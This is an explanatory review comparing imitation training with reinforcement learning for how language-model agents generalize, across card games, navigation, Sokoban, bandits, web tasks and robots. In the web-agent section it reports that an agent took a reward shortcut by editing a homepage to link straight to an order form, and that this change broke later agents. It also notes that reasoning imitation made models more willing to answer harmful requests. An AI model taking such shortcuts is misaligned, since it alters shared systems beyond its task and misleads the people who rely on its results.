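| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In the card scores, a hand counts as solved if any of up to five attempts succeeds, and a checking program gives feedback after each one. The navigation scores are the share of individual steps that match the expert's. Completing a whole route is much harder, and with images and altered directions, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of routes.

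Reinforcement learning did better on the altered rule in all four tasks, but it was still far from solving the card game. Chu and colleagues plot scores on the familiar rules as curves, and the image version of the card game is the only task where they report that imitation could not keep up. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists the same altered-rule gains in a table, along with familiar-rule gains of 15.3 points for the text card game and 15.0 for text navigation. If the figures come from the same runs, less than a quarter of the gain from reinforcement learning in the card game carried over to the altered rule, compared with almost three quarters in navigation.

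The fall to 1.3 per cent in navigation probably overstates how much the copy lost. The command for moving forward is the same under both rules, so a copy that got only the turning words wrong should still get the forward steps right. But the sample routes begin with a turn, and an episode ends when the model runs out of attempts, so a copy that answers "northwest" instead of "right" may never reach those steps.

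In navigation, the reward for an action is essentially whether it matches the expert's. The rewards therefore add almost no information about good routes beyond what is in the demonstrations, so the advantage of reinforcement learning must come from how it uses the same information.

Another test kept the compass directions but moved the model from New York to 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The model completed 3 routes (16.7 per cent) at the start, 14 (77.8 per cent) with reinforcement learning, and 2 (11.1 per cent) with more imitation instead. The gain from reinforcement learning is too large to be luck, but the loss from imitation is a single route and could be chance.

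### How equal the training was

Chu and colleagues gave the two methods equal amounts of compute. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, they estimate the compute for imitation as $6ND$. PPO also has to generate the model's own attempts, which adds $2N \times 6D$ in the card game, for a total of $18ND$. The imitation model can therefore train on three times as many tokens. If its performance on the altered rule falls as training continues, comparing the methods at equal compute makes imitation look worse than it would at its best stopping point.

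Reinforcement learning also helped more when the model could use feedback to try again. With the same amount of computing, Chu and colleagues found that it improved performance on the altered rule by 0.48 points with one attempt per hand, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. The main imitation runs gave no practice at using feedback, because each demonstration was a prompt followed by one correct answer. When Chu and colleagues used demonstrations that included mistakes and feedback, the imitation model still got worse on the altered rule. They concluded that the cause was imitation itself rather than the data.

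The altered-rule prompt printed in the paper first gives the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format gives them all the value 10. This may be a mistake only in the paper's examples. If the test used the same text, a model that counted face cards as 10 was following part of its instructions.

### Why the imitation stage was still needed

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Llama model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote rambling replies, in one case a Python program to search for the solution, so the checker could not find an equation to reward. A short imitation stage fixed the format. Whether a model needs this stage depends on the base model, since other researchers have trained stronger models by reinforcement learning alone.

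Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning did not repair a navigation model that had trained on imitation for too long. The model got fewer than 1 per cent of steps right under the altered rule when reinforcement learning began, and it still answered with compass directions when told to choose between left and right.

### A rule that never varied in training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Every training prompt in the card game contains the same sentence about face cards. A model that uses the sentence gives the same answers in training, and has the same loss, as one that ignores it, so imitation does not favour using it.

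They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the card game and on *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The Sokoban demonstrations used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols.

An imitation model trained only on answers scored zero when the commands had new names. Lin and colleagues then kept the new prompts but changed the scoring so that only the old commands counted. Qwen solved 93 per cent of these puzzles and Llama 90 per cent, which shows that the models could still solve Sokoban but kept using the old commands. In the card game, Llama solved 71 per cent of hands under the familiar rule, none with face cards worth 5, and 68 per cent when the prompt gave a new value but the scoring used the old one. Qwen, however, solved about a quarter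 of hands with face cards worth 5 or 7 and almost none when the scoring used the old value, so its failures need another explanation.

### What varied prompts fix

Lin and colleagues next made the rule vary during training. Each Sokoban prompt assigned random words to the four moves, and the card prompts gave face cards several different values, such as 8, 9, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning, and a combination of the two. The table gives success rates in the card game for Qwen:

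| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied rules | 78% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 95% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 96% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varying the rule during training tripled success when face cards were worth 5, but it hardly helped when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had used. The varied training values stayed low, so the model learned to read the rule without learning to work with larger numbers. The fixed prompt therefore only partly explains the original failure. Llama's results were similar, with success on the 11, 12 and 13 rule at 0 per cent after training on answers, 6 per cent with varied rules and 86 per cent with reasoning.

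Written reasoning allows the model to try several combinations before it commits to an equation, which probably explains why it helps with unfamiliar numbers. Sokoban shows what it does not fix:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Arbitrary symbols | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 84% | 33% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22% | 57% | 28% |
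| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 100% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 36% | 10% |

The scores in this table are again for Qwen. Reasoning alone left the model poor at using arbitrary symbols, and varied names alone made it slightly worse at harder puzzles. The combination did best on every test, but it still failed on 60 per cent of the hardest puzzles and solved fewer than a third of the five-card hands in the card game. Llama solved 37 per cent of those hands with reinforcement learning and 23 per cent with the combination.

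Lin and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the model's weights during imitation. For Llama in Sokoban, the strongest penalty raised success with arbitrary symbols from 0 to 67 per cent but cut success on familiar puzzles from 92 to 77 per cent. In the card game, the penalty never raised success under the 11, 12 and 13 rule above 10 per cent. Keeping the model close to its starting point preserves its ability to read instructions but limits how much it can learn.

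### Reinforcement learning inside the demonstrations

Lin and colleagues' final models learned only by imitation, but the written reasoning they imitated came from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on each game with GRPO, had it write 16 replies to each prompt, and kept the correct ones. The result therefore does not show that a system can do without reinforcement learning. The approach could still be useful to a company with many controllers to train, because the company could pay for reinforcement learning once and train its controllers to imitate the resulting model.

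The reinforcement-learning baseline was also weak in places. It started after only 10 steps of imitation, and for Llama in Sokoban it reached 43 per cent on familiar puzzles, compared with 99 per cent for imitation with reasoning. A better-tuned run might have closed the gap. The Sokoban reward, like the navigation reward, depended mainly on whether each move matched the expert's, so reinforcement learning had little chance to discover better strategies.

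The reported scores also come from the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) with the best average score across the test variants. This probably makes every method look better than it would in practice, and it raises scores most where performance rises and then falls during training.

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve instruction-following better in one case. When trained on a fixed prompt, Qwen scored 55 per cent with arbitrary symbols after reinforcement learning and 22 per cent after imitating reasoning. Lin and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with varied prompts, which might have done better than either.

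### An early peak, then a decline

Jin, Luan and colleagues tested models on the card game throughout training, not only at the end. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports the detailed scores. Llama's success rate under the altered rule peaked at 17.52 per cent early in imitation training, fell to 8.97 per cent by the end of that stage, and rose to 15.38 per cent after reinforcement learning. The corresponding figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 19.67, 17.09 and 19.66 per cent.

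Meanwhile, imitation kept improving accuracy on the familiar rule, and the loss on held-out familiar examples kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the problem. Jin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as restoring an ability that imitation had damaged rather than creating a new one, which fits the earlier account of GRPO as reweighting. They argue that Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with an imitation model whose performance on the changed rules had already fallen from its peak.

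The test has only 234 hands, so luck can noticeably affect the scores. Llama went from 41 solved hands to 21, then back up to 36. The fall is probably real, but the difference between 41 and 36 is too small to show that reinforcement learning could not match the peak. For Qwen, the whole fall and recovery amounts to six hands. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the peak. Between checkpoints 60 and 150, Llama's scores moved between 13 and 18 per cent with no clear trend.

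One reason for the decline may be that a hand can have several solutions. For the ace, three, king and six, (10 × 3) − (6 × 1) and (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) both equal 24. Minimising the imitation loss makes the demonstrated solution more likely and the other less likely, while a reward for reaching 24 is the same for both.

### How far recovery depends on the starting checkpoint

Jin and colleagues then started reinforcement learning from many points in the imitation run. For Llama, it helped on the altered rule only when it started between about checkpoint 420 and checkpoint 1,200. They suggest that PPO needs a mix of successes and failures, and that it worked when the starting model solved roughly 40 to 80 per cent of familiar hands.

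Their results for Qwen with GRPO make that explanation less convincing:

| Imitation checkpoint | Familiar rule before GRPO | Altered rule before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 500 | 32.1% | 15.4% → 18.4% |
| 800 | 46.6% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
| 1,100 | 57.3% | 13.7% → 16.2% |
| 1,300 | 60.7% | 18.0% → 8.6% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% | 12.8% → 9.8% |

GRPO helped at all eight checkpoints tested from 400 to 1,100 and hurt at the three tested before and the five after. Any single difference could be chance, but such a regular pattern probably isn't. The pattern does not match the 40 to 80 per cent range of familiar-rule accuracy, because GRPO helped at checkpoint 500, where the model solved fewer than 40 per cent of familiar hands, and hurt at 1,300, where it solved 61 per cent. The starting checkpoint matters, but familiar-rule accuracy is not a reliable way to choose it.

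Reinforcement learning may be useful even if it only restores lost ability, because finding the early peak requires a test on the altered rule, and a company may not know which rules will change. Jin and colleagues liken reinforcement learning to methods that limit overfitting without anyone having to choose when to stop training. The comparison is only partly right, because the company still has to start from a suitable checkpoint.

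Imitation training itself might also be changed to cause less forgetting. Jin and colleagues found that it mostly rotates the directions on which a weight matrix acts and hardly changes how strongly the matrix acts along each. When they blocked changes to the most important directions, success at checkpoint 800 rose from 6.0 to 11.5 per cent under altered rules and from 64.0 to 66.7 per cent under familiar ones. The result is preliminary, but the method needed no rewards.

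### Whether the three accounts fit together

All three groups found that training a model for a long time to imitate under one fixed rule can ruin its performance under another. Lin and colleagues reproduced the early rise and later collapse in performance before they changed the data. The evidence conflicts with two stronger claims.

Chu and colleagues' claim that imitation itself causes the failure is too strong. Their more varied demonstrations added mistakes and feedback but kept the same rule, so the model could still imitate them without using the stated rule. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule, models trained by imitation learned to follow new rules.

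Reinforcement learning may also be able to do better than the imitation peak. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen solved 80 per cent of hands under the 11, 12 and 13 rule after reinforcement learning, compared with under 20 per cent at any checkpoint in Jin and colleagues' Qwen runs. Lin and colleagues first trained the model for a few steps to imitate written reasoning, and they let it reason before answering. Imitating full reasoning reached 86 per cent, so the format of the answer seems to matter far more in this game than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

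### When longer imitation helps

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results that complicate the advice to stop early. They trained models to imitate long written solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. Performance on several of those subjects fell at first, then rose above the original model's level as training continued. The order was reversed in the card game. Long reasoning is harder to learn than a short equation, so a brief imitation run may stop when performance is at its lowest.

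In one comparison, Ren and colleagues kept the number of training steps and the batch size fixed. A model trained on eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while one trained on a single pass through 20,000 scored 46.8 per cent. More variety may therefore not help if the model has too little time to learn from each example. With a larger batch, eight passes through all 20,000 examples reached 63.3 per cent.

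Ren and colleagues also used worked solutions from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints. Training Qwen3-14B to imitate them raised its score on the science questions from 44.1 to 53.0 per cent, while the smaller Qwen3-8B gained only 1.9 points. Imitating reasoning can thus teach habits that carry over to very different tasks, at least in a capable model. But long reasoning also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, so a model can improve on unfamiliar tasks while becoming less safe.

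### Matching the number of attempts

Comparisons of the two methods often give them different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning may sample eight replies to a problem, while the imitation model gets one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of this difference by training on mathematics and testing on other kinds of reasoning.

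Imitation trained on one solution per problem matched reinforcement learning at mathematics but did worse on the other tests. When Hou and colleagues trained it on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it came close to reinforcement learning. Trained on all of the roughly 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones, it did about as well. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of the attempts came from a model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model.

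As with Lin and colleagues' demonstrations, most of that data came from a model that had already learned from rewards. The tests of other reasoning may also partly measure formatting. With one solution per problem from the larger model, the imitation model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10 per cent. A score that low suggests the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the model's output.

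Reinforcement learning with GRPO also selects its data in effect, because it learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes giving imitation training the same advantage by removing the hardest examples, or both the hardest and the easiest.

More varied demonstrations can improve the results of later reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, chose two equally large sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied methods and one with similar methods. They trained a model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning. On types of puzzle missing from the demonstrations, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts. Varied solutions also gave better results in Sokoban.

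That is a large difference from demonstrations alone, though it comes from single runs. The proposed explanation is that varied solutions give GRPO more prompts with both successes and failures. There is little direct evidence for this. In a separate pair of models tested before reinforcement learning, one had both successes and failures on 35 of 64 mathematics prompts, and the other on 30.

### A fairer test for controllers

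LLMLight's fixed list of four phases has the same weakness as the fixed card rule. Swapping two of the phase codes in the prompt would be an easy test. In Lai and colleagues' example, seven cars are waiting to turn left from the north and south, and none from the east and west. If the prompt swaps the codes for those two left-turn phases, a model that uses the new codes will still clear the seven cars, while one that has memorised the old codes will give the green light to empty lanes.

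Lin and colleagues' Qwen model lost much of its Sokoban performance when the commands changed, even after reinforcement learning, so refined controllers also need to be tested with changed commands.

For a fair comparison, the imitation-only model must also be trained on demonstrations that are as varied as the conditions used in reinforcement learning and include similar amounts of written reasoning. Otherwise, improvements that come from more varied training can be wrongly attributed to rewards.

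Researchers should also choose the stopping point for each model in the same way. The control suggested for REG-TSC, which continues imitation for as long as refinement lasts, could stop training the imitation-only model after its best point, as in the card game, or before it, as with long reasoning. A better method is to save checkpoints from both runs, pick the best from each on one set of unusual junctions, such as three-armed ones, and test those on another, such as five-armed ones.

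Training of REG-TSC's imitation-only model may also have stopped at a poor point. If the refined model kept most of its lead after both of these controls, much more of that lead could be attributed to the rewards.

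## Web tasks and bandit problems: when refinement has little to work with

PPO gave LLMLight no clear gain over imitation, and it was hard to tell whether the method or its settings were at fault. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the training settings for a model that operates web pages, and found none that clearly improved it. When they changed only the tasks, the same training worked.

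### A web agent that GRPO did not improve

The model is Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters. The tasks come from MiniWoB, a collection of small web pages, and include choosing from a menu and filling in a field. At each step the model reads a description of the page and replies with one action, such as a click. Every step in an episode earns a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Gan and colleagues started from an imitation-trained model, though they do not describe its demonstrations. They ran GRPO 18 times, varying the *learning rate* (how far each update moves the weights), the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the clipping, the random seed and the starting model itself. They tested each result on 55 episodes, five for each of 11 tasks. In these tests the model always wrote its most probable output, which is called *greedy* decoding. Without the penalty, the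 results were:

| Learning rate in GRPO | Episodes solved |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.1% |
| 0.000003 | 52.7% |
| 0.000005 | 49.1% |
| 0.00001 | 33.3% |
| 0.00002 | 0% |

The gain at the lowest learning rate is two episodes out of 55, and six training runs with that setting averaged 49.7 per cent. At the two highest rates, the model mostly failed by writing invalid commands. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the collapse at the highest rate, but the model had the same result as the imitation-only model on each of the 55 episodes. Raising the learning rate gradually and then lowering it also prevented some of the damage but produced no clear gain.

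Gan and colleagues tried to locate the damage by copying the original weights back into a damaged model one part at a time. In a model trained at 0.00001, restoring only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, raised success on the harder tasks from 11 per cent back to the imitation-only level of 37 per cent. Restoring any one part failed to repair a model trained at 0.00002.

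The model fails half the time on the 11 tasks, so Gan and colleagues overstate its performance when they describe them as largely mastered. It solved seven of the tasks only sometimes, and on those seven the best GRPO run solved 15 of 35 episodes, compared with 13 before GRPO. A shortage of groups containing both successes and failures doesn't obviously explain the small gain. The model succeeded in roughly 35 per cent of its random samples, and if that rate held for every task, 97 per cent of groups of eight would contain both.

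The imitation stage may not have taught the model much either. GRPO at the lowest rate also reached 52.7 per cent when it started from the original Qwen model. That rate barely changes the model's behaviour, so the original was probably about as good as the imitation-trained model on these tasks.

Training on a better teacher's demonstrations did help. In a small pilot on five tasks, an expert's demonstrations raised the original model's success from 15 to 24 episodes out of 30, while GRPO did not improve success from any starting point. The pilot is the paper's main evidence for spending effort on demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but 30 episodes is a small sample.

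### Ten tasks where GRPO worked

To check that their training method could work at all, Gan and colleagues ran the imitation-only model on all 119 MiniWoB tasks, once with greedy decoding and once with random sampling. They chose ten tasks on which sampling succeeded more often than greedy decoding. In one of these, drawing a line, 58 per cent of the samples succeeded, while greedy decoding never did.

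On the ten tasks, the imitation-only model solved 10 of 50 episodes (20 per cent) and the best GRPO run solved 21 (42 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for this 22-point gain is 8 to 40 points. Five of the six runs improved on the starting model. The other fell to 14 per cent, although a run with the same learning rate and a different random seed reached 38. The six runs averaged 33 per cent, so 13 points is a fairer estimate of the gain than 22.

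The way Gan and colleagues chose the tasks could have inflated even that figure. They list greedy success rates for four of the ten, and all are 0 or 20 per cent, which is consistent with five attempts per task. A model that solves a task half the time has a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in five attempts, so some of the 119 tasks probably looked harder than they were. If those attempts also served as the baseline, a retrained model would tend to score higher even if it had learned nothing. Choosing tasks on one set of episodes and testing on another would remove this problem.

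The experiment also needs a comparison with the imitation-only model using random sampling. On the four listed tasks, that model succeeded 47 per cent of the time with sampling and 10 per cent with greedy decoding. These four may be the most extreme of the ten, but GRPO may mostly have raised the success rate of greedy decoding to what the model already achieved with sampling. Sampling from the imitation-only model could have given much of the same benefit without GRPO.

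### Checking for headroom before training

Gan and colleagues propose measuring *headroom* before paying for refinement:

$$\text{headroom} = \text{success rate when sampling} - \text{success rate when greedy}$$

Headroom was negative on the original 11 tasks, where sampling scored 32 to 38 per cent and greedy decoding scored 49 per cent. Gan and colleagues argue that GRPO can improve a model only when headroom is positive, because it learns from samples and so can only move the model towards results that sampling reaches.

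This is wrong as a strict rule for averages. Suppose a model faces two equally common situations. In the first, it gives the right action a probability of 60 per cent. In the second, it gives the right action 20 per cent and its most likely wrong action 30 per cent. Greedy decoding succeeds 50 per cent of the time and sampling 40 per cent, so headroom is −10 points. But GRPO can still learn from the sampled successes in the second situation. If it doubles the weight of the right action there, that action's probability rises to 33 per cent and the wrong action's falls to 25, so greedy decoding succeeds in both situations.

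The check is more useful when applied to each hard situation separately. A company could save a set of such situations, run the imitation-only model greedily on each, and then draw 16 random samples:

| Greedy attempt | Random samples | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Nearly all succeed | Nothing, since there is little to gain |
| Fails | Some succeed | Refinement |
| Fails | None succeed | More demonstrations, or a better teacher |

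If the true success rate is 10 per cent, sixteen samples have an 81 per cent chance of including at least one success. At 1 per cent they will usually include none, and refinement would be slow anyway because most groups would give no learning signal.

Headroom also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of zero, sampling is the same as greedy decoding, so headroom is zero. At a high temperature, one random mistake can make an episode with several steps fail. The check should therefore use the same temperature as the planned training.

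A traffic controller's decisions can't simply be scored as successes or failures, but a simulator can restart from the same queues for each phase the model samples and compare the resulting delays. Doing this separately for each junction shape would show where further training might help REG-TSC, whose sampling rule is based only on where rewards are low.

### Learning when to explore

Even when a model has room to improve, reinforcement learning may not be the best way to improve it. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, and each choice reveals one noisy payoff. The agent has to balance choosing the option that looks best so far against trying options it has hardly tried. Its *regret* is the total expected payoff it loses by not always choosing the best option.

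A standard solution is the *upper confidence bound* algorithm (UCB). It gives each option $a$ the score

$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

and picks the highest. $Q_a$ is the option's average payoff so far, $N_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it, $t$ the total number of choices, and $C$ a constant that sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. Suppose $C$ is 0.5 and the agent has made 18 choices. An option with an average of 0.6 over 16 tries scores 0.81, and one with an average of 0.5 over two tries scores 1.10. UCB picks the less familiar option, because it could easily turn out to be better.

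Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had Google's Gemma 2 models choose among ten options 50 times. The model with 2 billion weights tried only four of the ten options on average, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried six or seven. When told to calculate UCB scores, the largest model identified the right option 87 per cent of the time, so ignorance of UCB was not the main problem. But in those cases it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the best option it had already tried.

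Reinforcement learning on the payoffs raised the share of options that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points and reduced its regret, though not to UCB's level. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model chose an untried option raised the share from about 50 to 70 per cent. Imitating UCB brought regret close to UCB's, whether or not the demonstrations included the calculations. Making the largest model try every option once at the start nearly closed the gap with UCB without any training.

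Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, ran a similar comparison with five options and 300 choices, using Qwen2.5 models. In the table, extra regret is the difference in average payoff from UCB, multiplied by 300:

| Training | 3B: best option chosen | 3B: extra regret | 7B: best option chosen | 7B: extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 183 | 63.1% | 75 |
| Reinforcement learning on payoffs | 49.1% | 105 | 79.8% | 9 |
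| Reinforcement learning on matching UCB | 71.2% | 27 | 85.7% | −3 |
| Imitation of UCB's calculations | 80.8% | 0 | 81.3% | −3 |

UCB chose the best option 80.6 per cent of the time. For the 7-billion-weight model, all three methods came close to that or beat it. For the smaller model, imitation was far better than learning from payoffs and used about 33,000 demonstrated decisions, whereas a full reinforcement learning run generated 1.6 million.

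The rows for the smaller model also suggest why it learns so slowly from payoffs. Trying an unfamiliar option usually lowers the immediate payoff, and any gain comes many choices later. When each choice was instead rewarded immediately for matching UCB, the same model did much better.

Reinforcement learning changed UCB's rule along the way. The 7-billion-weight model came to use a bonus that depends only on how often it has tried an option:

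$$Q_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_a+1)}{N_a}}$$

In UCB, the bonus for a neglected option grows with $t$, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. In the learned version, the bonus stays fixed until the next try, so an option with bad early results may never be tried again. The trained model never chose the best option in the second half of 6 of 64 runs, compared with 3 for UCB and none for the untrained model. A higher average can therefore come with more runs that fail completely, although these counts are small.

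Models that had imitated UCB only on payoffs of 0 or 1 made arithmetic errors when payoffs were negative, and in one test the 7-billion-weight model did not follow the scores it had calculated in 78 per cent of its choices. The model rewarded for matching UCB handled the change better. But a 7-billion-weight model that had imitated UCB on payoffs including negative numbers agreed with UCB on most choices in every kind of problem tested. As with the card games, more varied demonstrations might have prevented the errors. The trained models still did poorly when noisier payoffs made the best option harder to identify.

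The bandit results show that imitating a good teacher can work better than learning from payoffs. Neither research team tried reinforcement learning on a model that had already imitated UCB, so the results don't show whether it would improve such a model further.

### One score for a whole game

Unlike in bandits, each action in most control problems changes the situations that follow, which adds another difficulty. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) adapts GRPO to such problems with a method called MS-GRPO. The model plays several games from the same starting position, and MS-GRPO compares each game's total reward with the group's average. It then gives every action in a game the same advantage, much as Traffic-R1's second stage does.

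The method also chooses which games to learn from. It might generate 100 games but train on 25, favouring those whose rewards are furthest from the average. Suppose 2 of the 100 succeed, with a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The advantages are about 7 for each success and −0.14 for each failure, so both successes will almost certainly be among the 25. If the 25 were chosen at random, each success would have only a 25% chance of being included. Choosing games this way makes better use of rare successes, but it can't help when there are none. On the game Snake, training on 25 chosen games out of 100 gave an average score of −0.72, compared with −0.86 for training on all 100 and −1.00 for generating only 25.

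Dilkes and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B and skipped the imitation stage. On Frozen Lake, a small grid where the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole, eight training runs raised the average score from −0.16 to 0.57. A model with 72 billion weights scored 0.38 without training. Part of the gain probably came from learning to write valid moves, since only the penalty for invalid moves can bring a score below zero.

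The results on Snake were much less consistent. The small model's average score rose from −2.61 to −1.49, with a standard deviation of 1.09 between runs. Its best run scored 0.45, beating the untrained 72-billion-weight model's −1.26, but its average was still below that model's score. A small network built for the game scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues suspect that the runs explored too little and that sharing one score among all the moves was too crude.

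In another version of Snake, the prompt described the apples as poisonous, and eating one lost the player a point. The best Snake model did considerably worse on this version than it had before training, apparently because it kept seeking apples. Reinforcement learning under one fixed rule can therefore cause the same kind of failure as imitation did in the card games.

### What imitation has to leave for refinement

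On an extended version of Gan and colleagues' web tasks, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, did get a clear gain from GRPO. Their student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and its teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion. They also used WorkArena, a set of longer office tasks such as ordering equipment and filtering lists. The table shows success rates on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks left out of training:

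| Model | MiniWoB++, trained tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, trained tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Both | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

The results on the trained WorkArena tasks are the best evidence here that imitation has to come first. Reinforcement learning did not improve a model that succeeded 8 per cent of the time, but it added 7 percentage points once imitation had raised success to 28 per cent. On the easier MiniWoB++ tasks, where the untuned student already succeeded fairly often, reinforcement learning helped even without imitation. Refinement can work only if the starting model has some chance of choosing the right action in the hard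 cases.

Too much imitation can also remove that chance. Vattikonda and colleagues found that the model's outputs became much less varied early in imitation training, and a model nearly certain of a wrong action will seldom try anything else. The best results came from switching to reinforcement learning early, though not immediately. On MiniWoB++, this matched the best imitation-only score with about 55 per cent of the computing. Giving more practice to partly mastered tasks helped when reinforcement learning started from the untuned model but hurt after imitation, which is another reason to test REG-TSC's sampling rule against equal practice.

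Several differences could explain why Vattikonda and colleagues found a gain on MiniWoB++ and Gan and colleagues did not. Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 combinations of settings and reported the best runs, which inflates their scores. Their best temperature was only 0.25, which keeps samples close to the model's most likely output. Their student had also learned a great deal in the imitation stage, whereas Gan and colleagues' student may have learned very little.

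Refinement helped less on new tasks than on those used in training. The gain fell from 12.0 to 6.6 points on MiniWoB++ and from 7.0 to 2.4 on WorkArena, and the 2.4-point gain is within the margin of error. Agents also learned some unwanted shortcuts from the rewards. One agent that was supposed to order hardware through a catalogue edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The change stayed in place and caused later agents to fail.

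Fourteen of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained completely unsolved after both stages. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limits and the rarity of rewards. A stronger teacher might have helped with some of them, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 70 per cent on the new WorkArena tasks, compared with 44 per cent for the Llama teacher.

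## Robots: demonstrations, forgetting and practice

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a language model extended to take in camera images as well as text and to output robot movements. The term comes from RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that RT-2 received an instruction and a camera image and output numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". These set the position, angle and opening of the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, often dozens of times per task.

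People collected the demonstrations by steering 13 robots by remote control more than 130,000 times over 17 months. RT-2 kept some of what it had learned from the internet. For example, it moved a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift, even though she wasn't in the robot data.

OpenVLA, a later open model with 7 billion weights, works similarly. It divides the range of each movement into 256 levels, each with its own token. Its imitation loss counts only these tokens, so long written reasoning can't dominate the loss as it can for a traffic controller. Some newer VLAs, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, produce a short series of continuous movements instead.

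### Changing the scene, the instruction and the movement

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested OpenVLA on a simulated task, which was to put an object on a plate. In training they varied the object, the look of the table, and where the object and plate were. They then tested three kinds of unfamiliar condition separately:

- *Vision*: new tables, and textures or noise laid over the image.
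- *Meaning*: new objects and containers, rephrased instructions, and extra items on the table that the robot had to ignore.
- *Execution*: objects outside the usual area, a new starting pose for the arm, and an object that jumped to a new place partway through.

The imitation model learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The reinforcement learning model started with only 140 demonstrations and then practised with PPO. It earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Averaging the success rates within each group of tests gives:

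| Test conditions | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Share of familiar success kept, imitation | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 78% | 94% | – | – |
| Vision | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Meaning | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable on vision, and both did keep a similar share of their success rate from familiar scenes. Reinforcement learning succeeded more often on all five vision tests, but its lead was no larger than it had been in those scenes.

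The difference in execution is much larger. When the arm started in a new pose, imitation succeeded 34 per cent of the time and reinforcement learning 80 per cent. When the object moved partway through, the figures were 29 and 75 per cent. The imitation model often kept moving towards where the object had been.

Liu and colleagues trained imitation models on up to 64,000 demonstrations, but success stopped improving beyond about 16,000, both in familiar scenes and with new objects and tables. This is probably because the demonstrations all followed similar paths and none showed how to recover from a missed grasp or a moved object. The planner could have produced such recoveries on demand, so more varied demonstrations might still have closed much of the gap.

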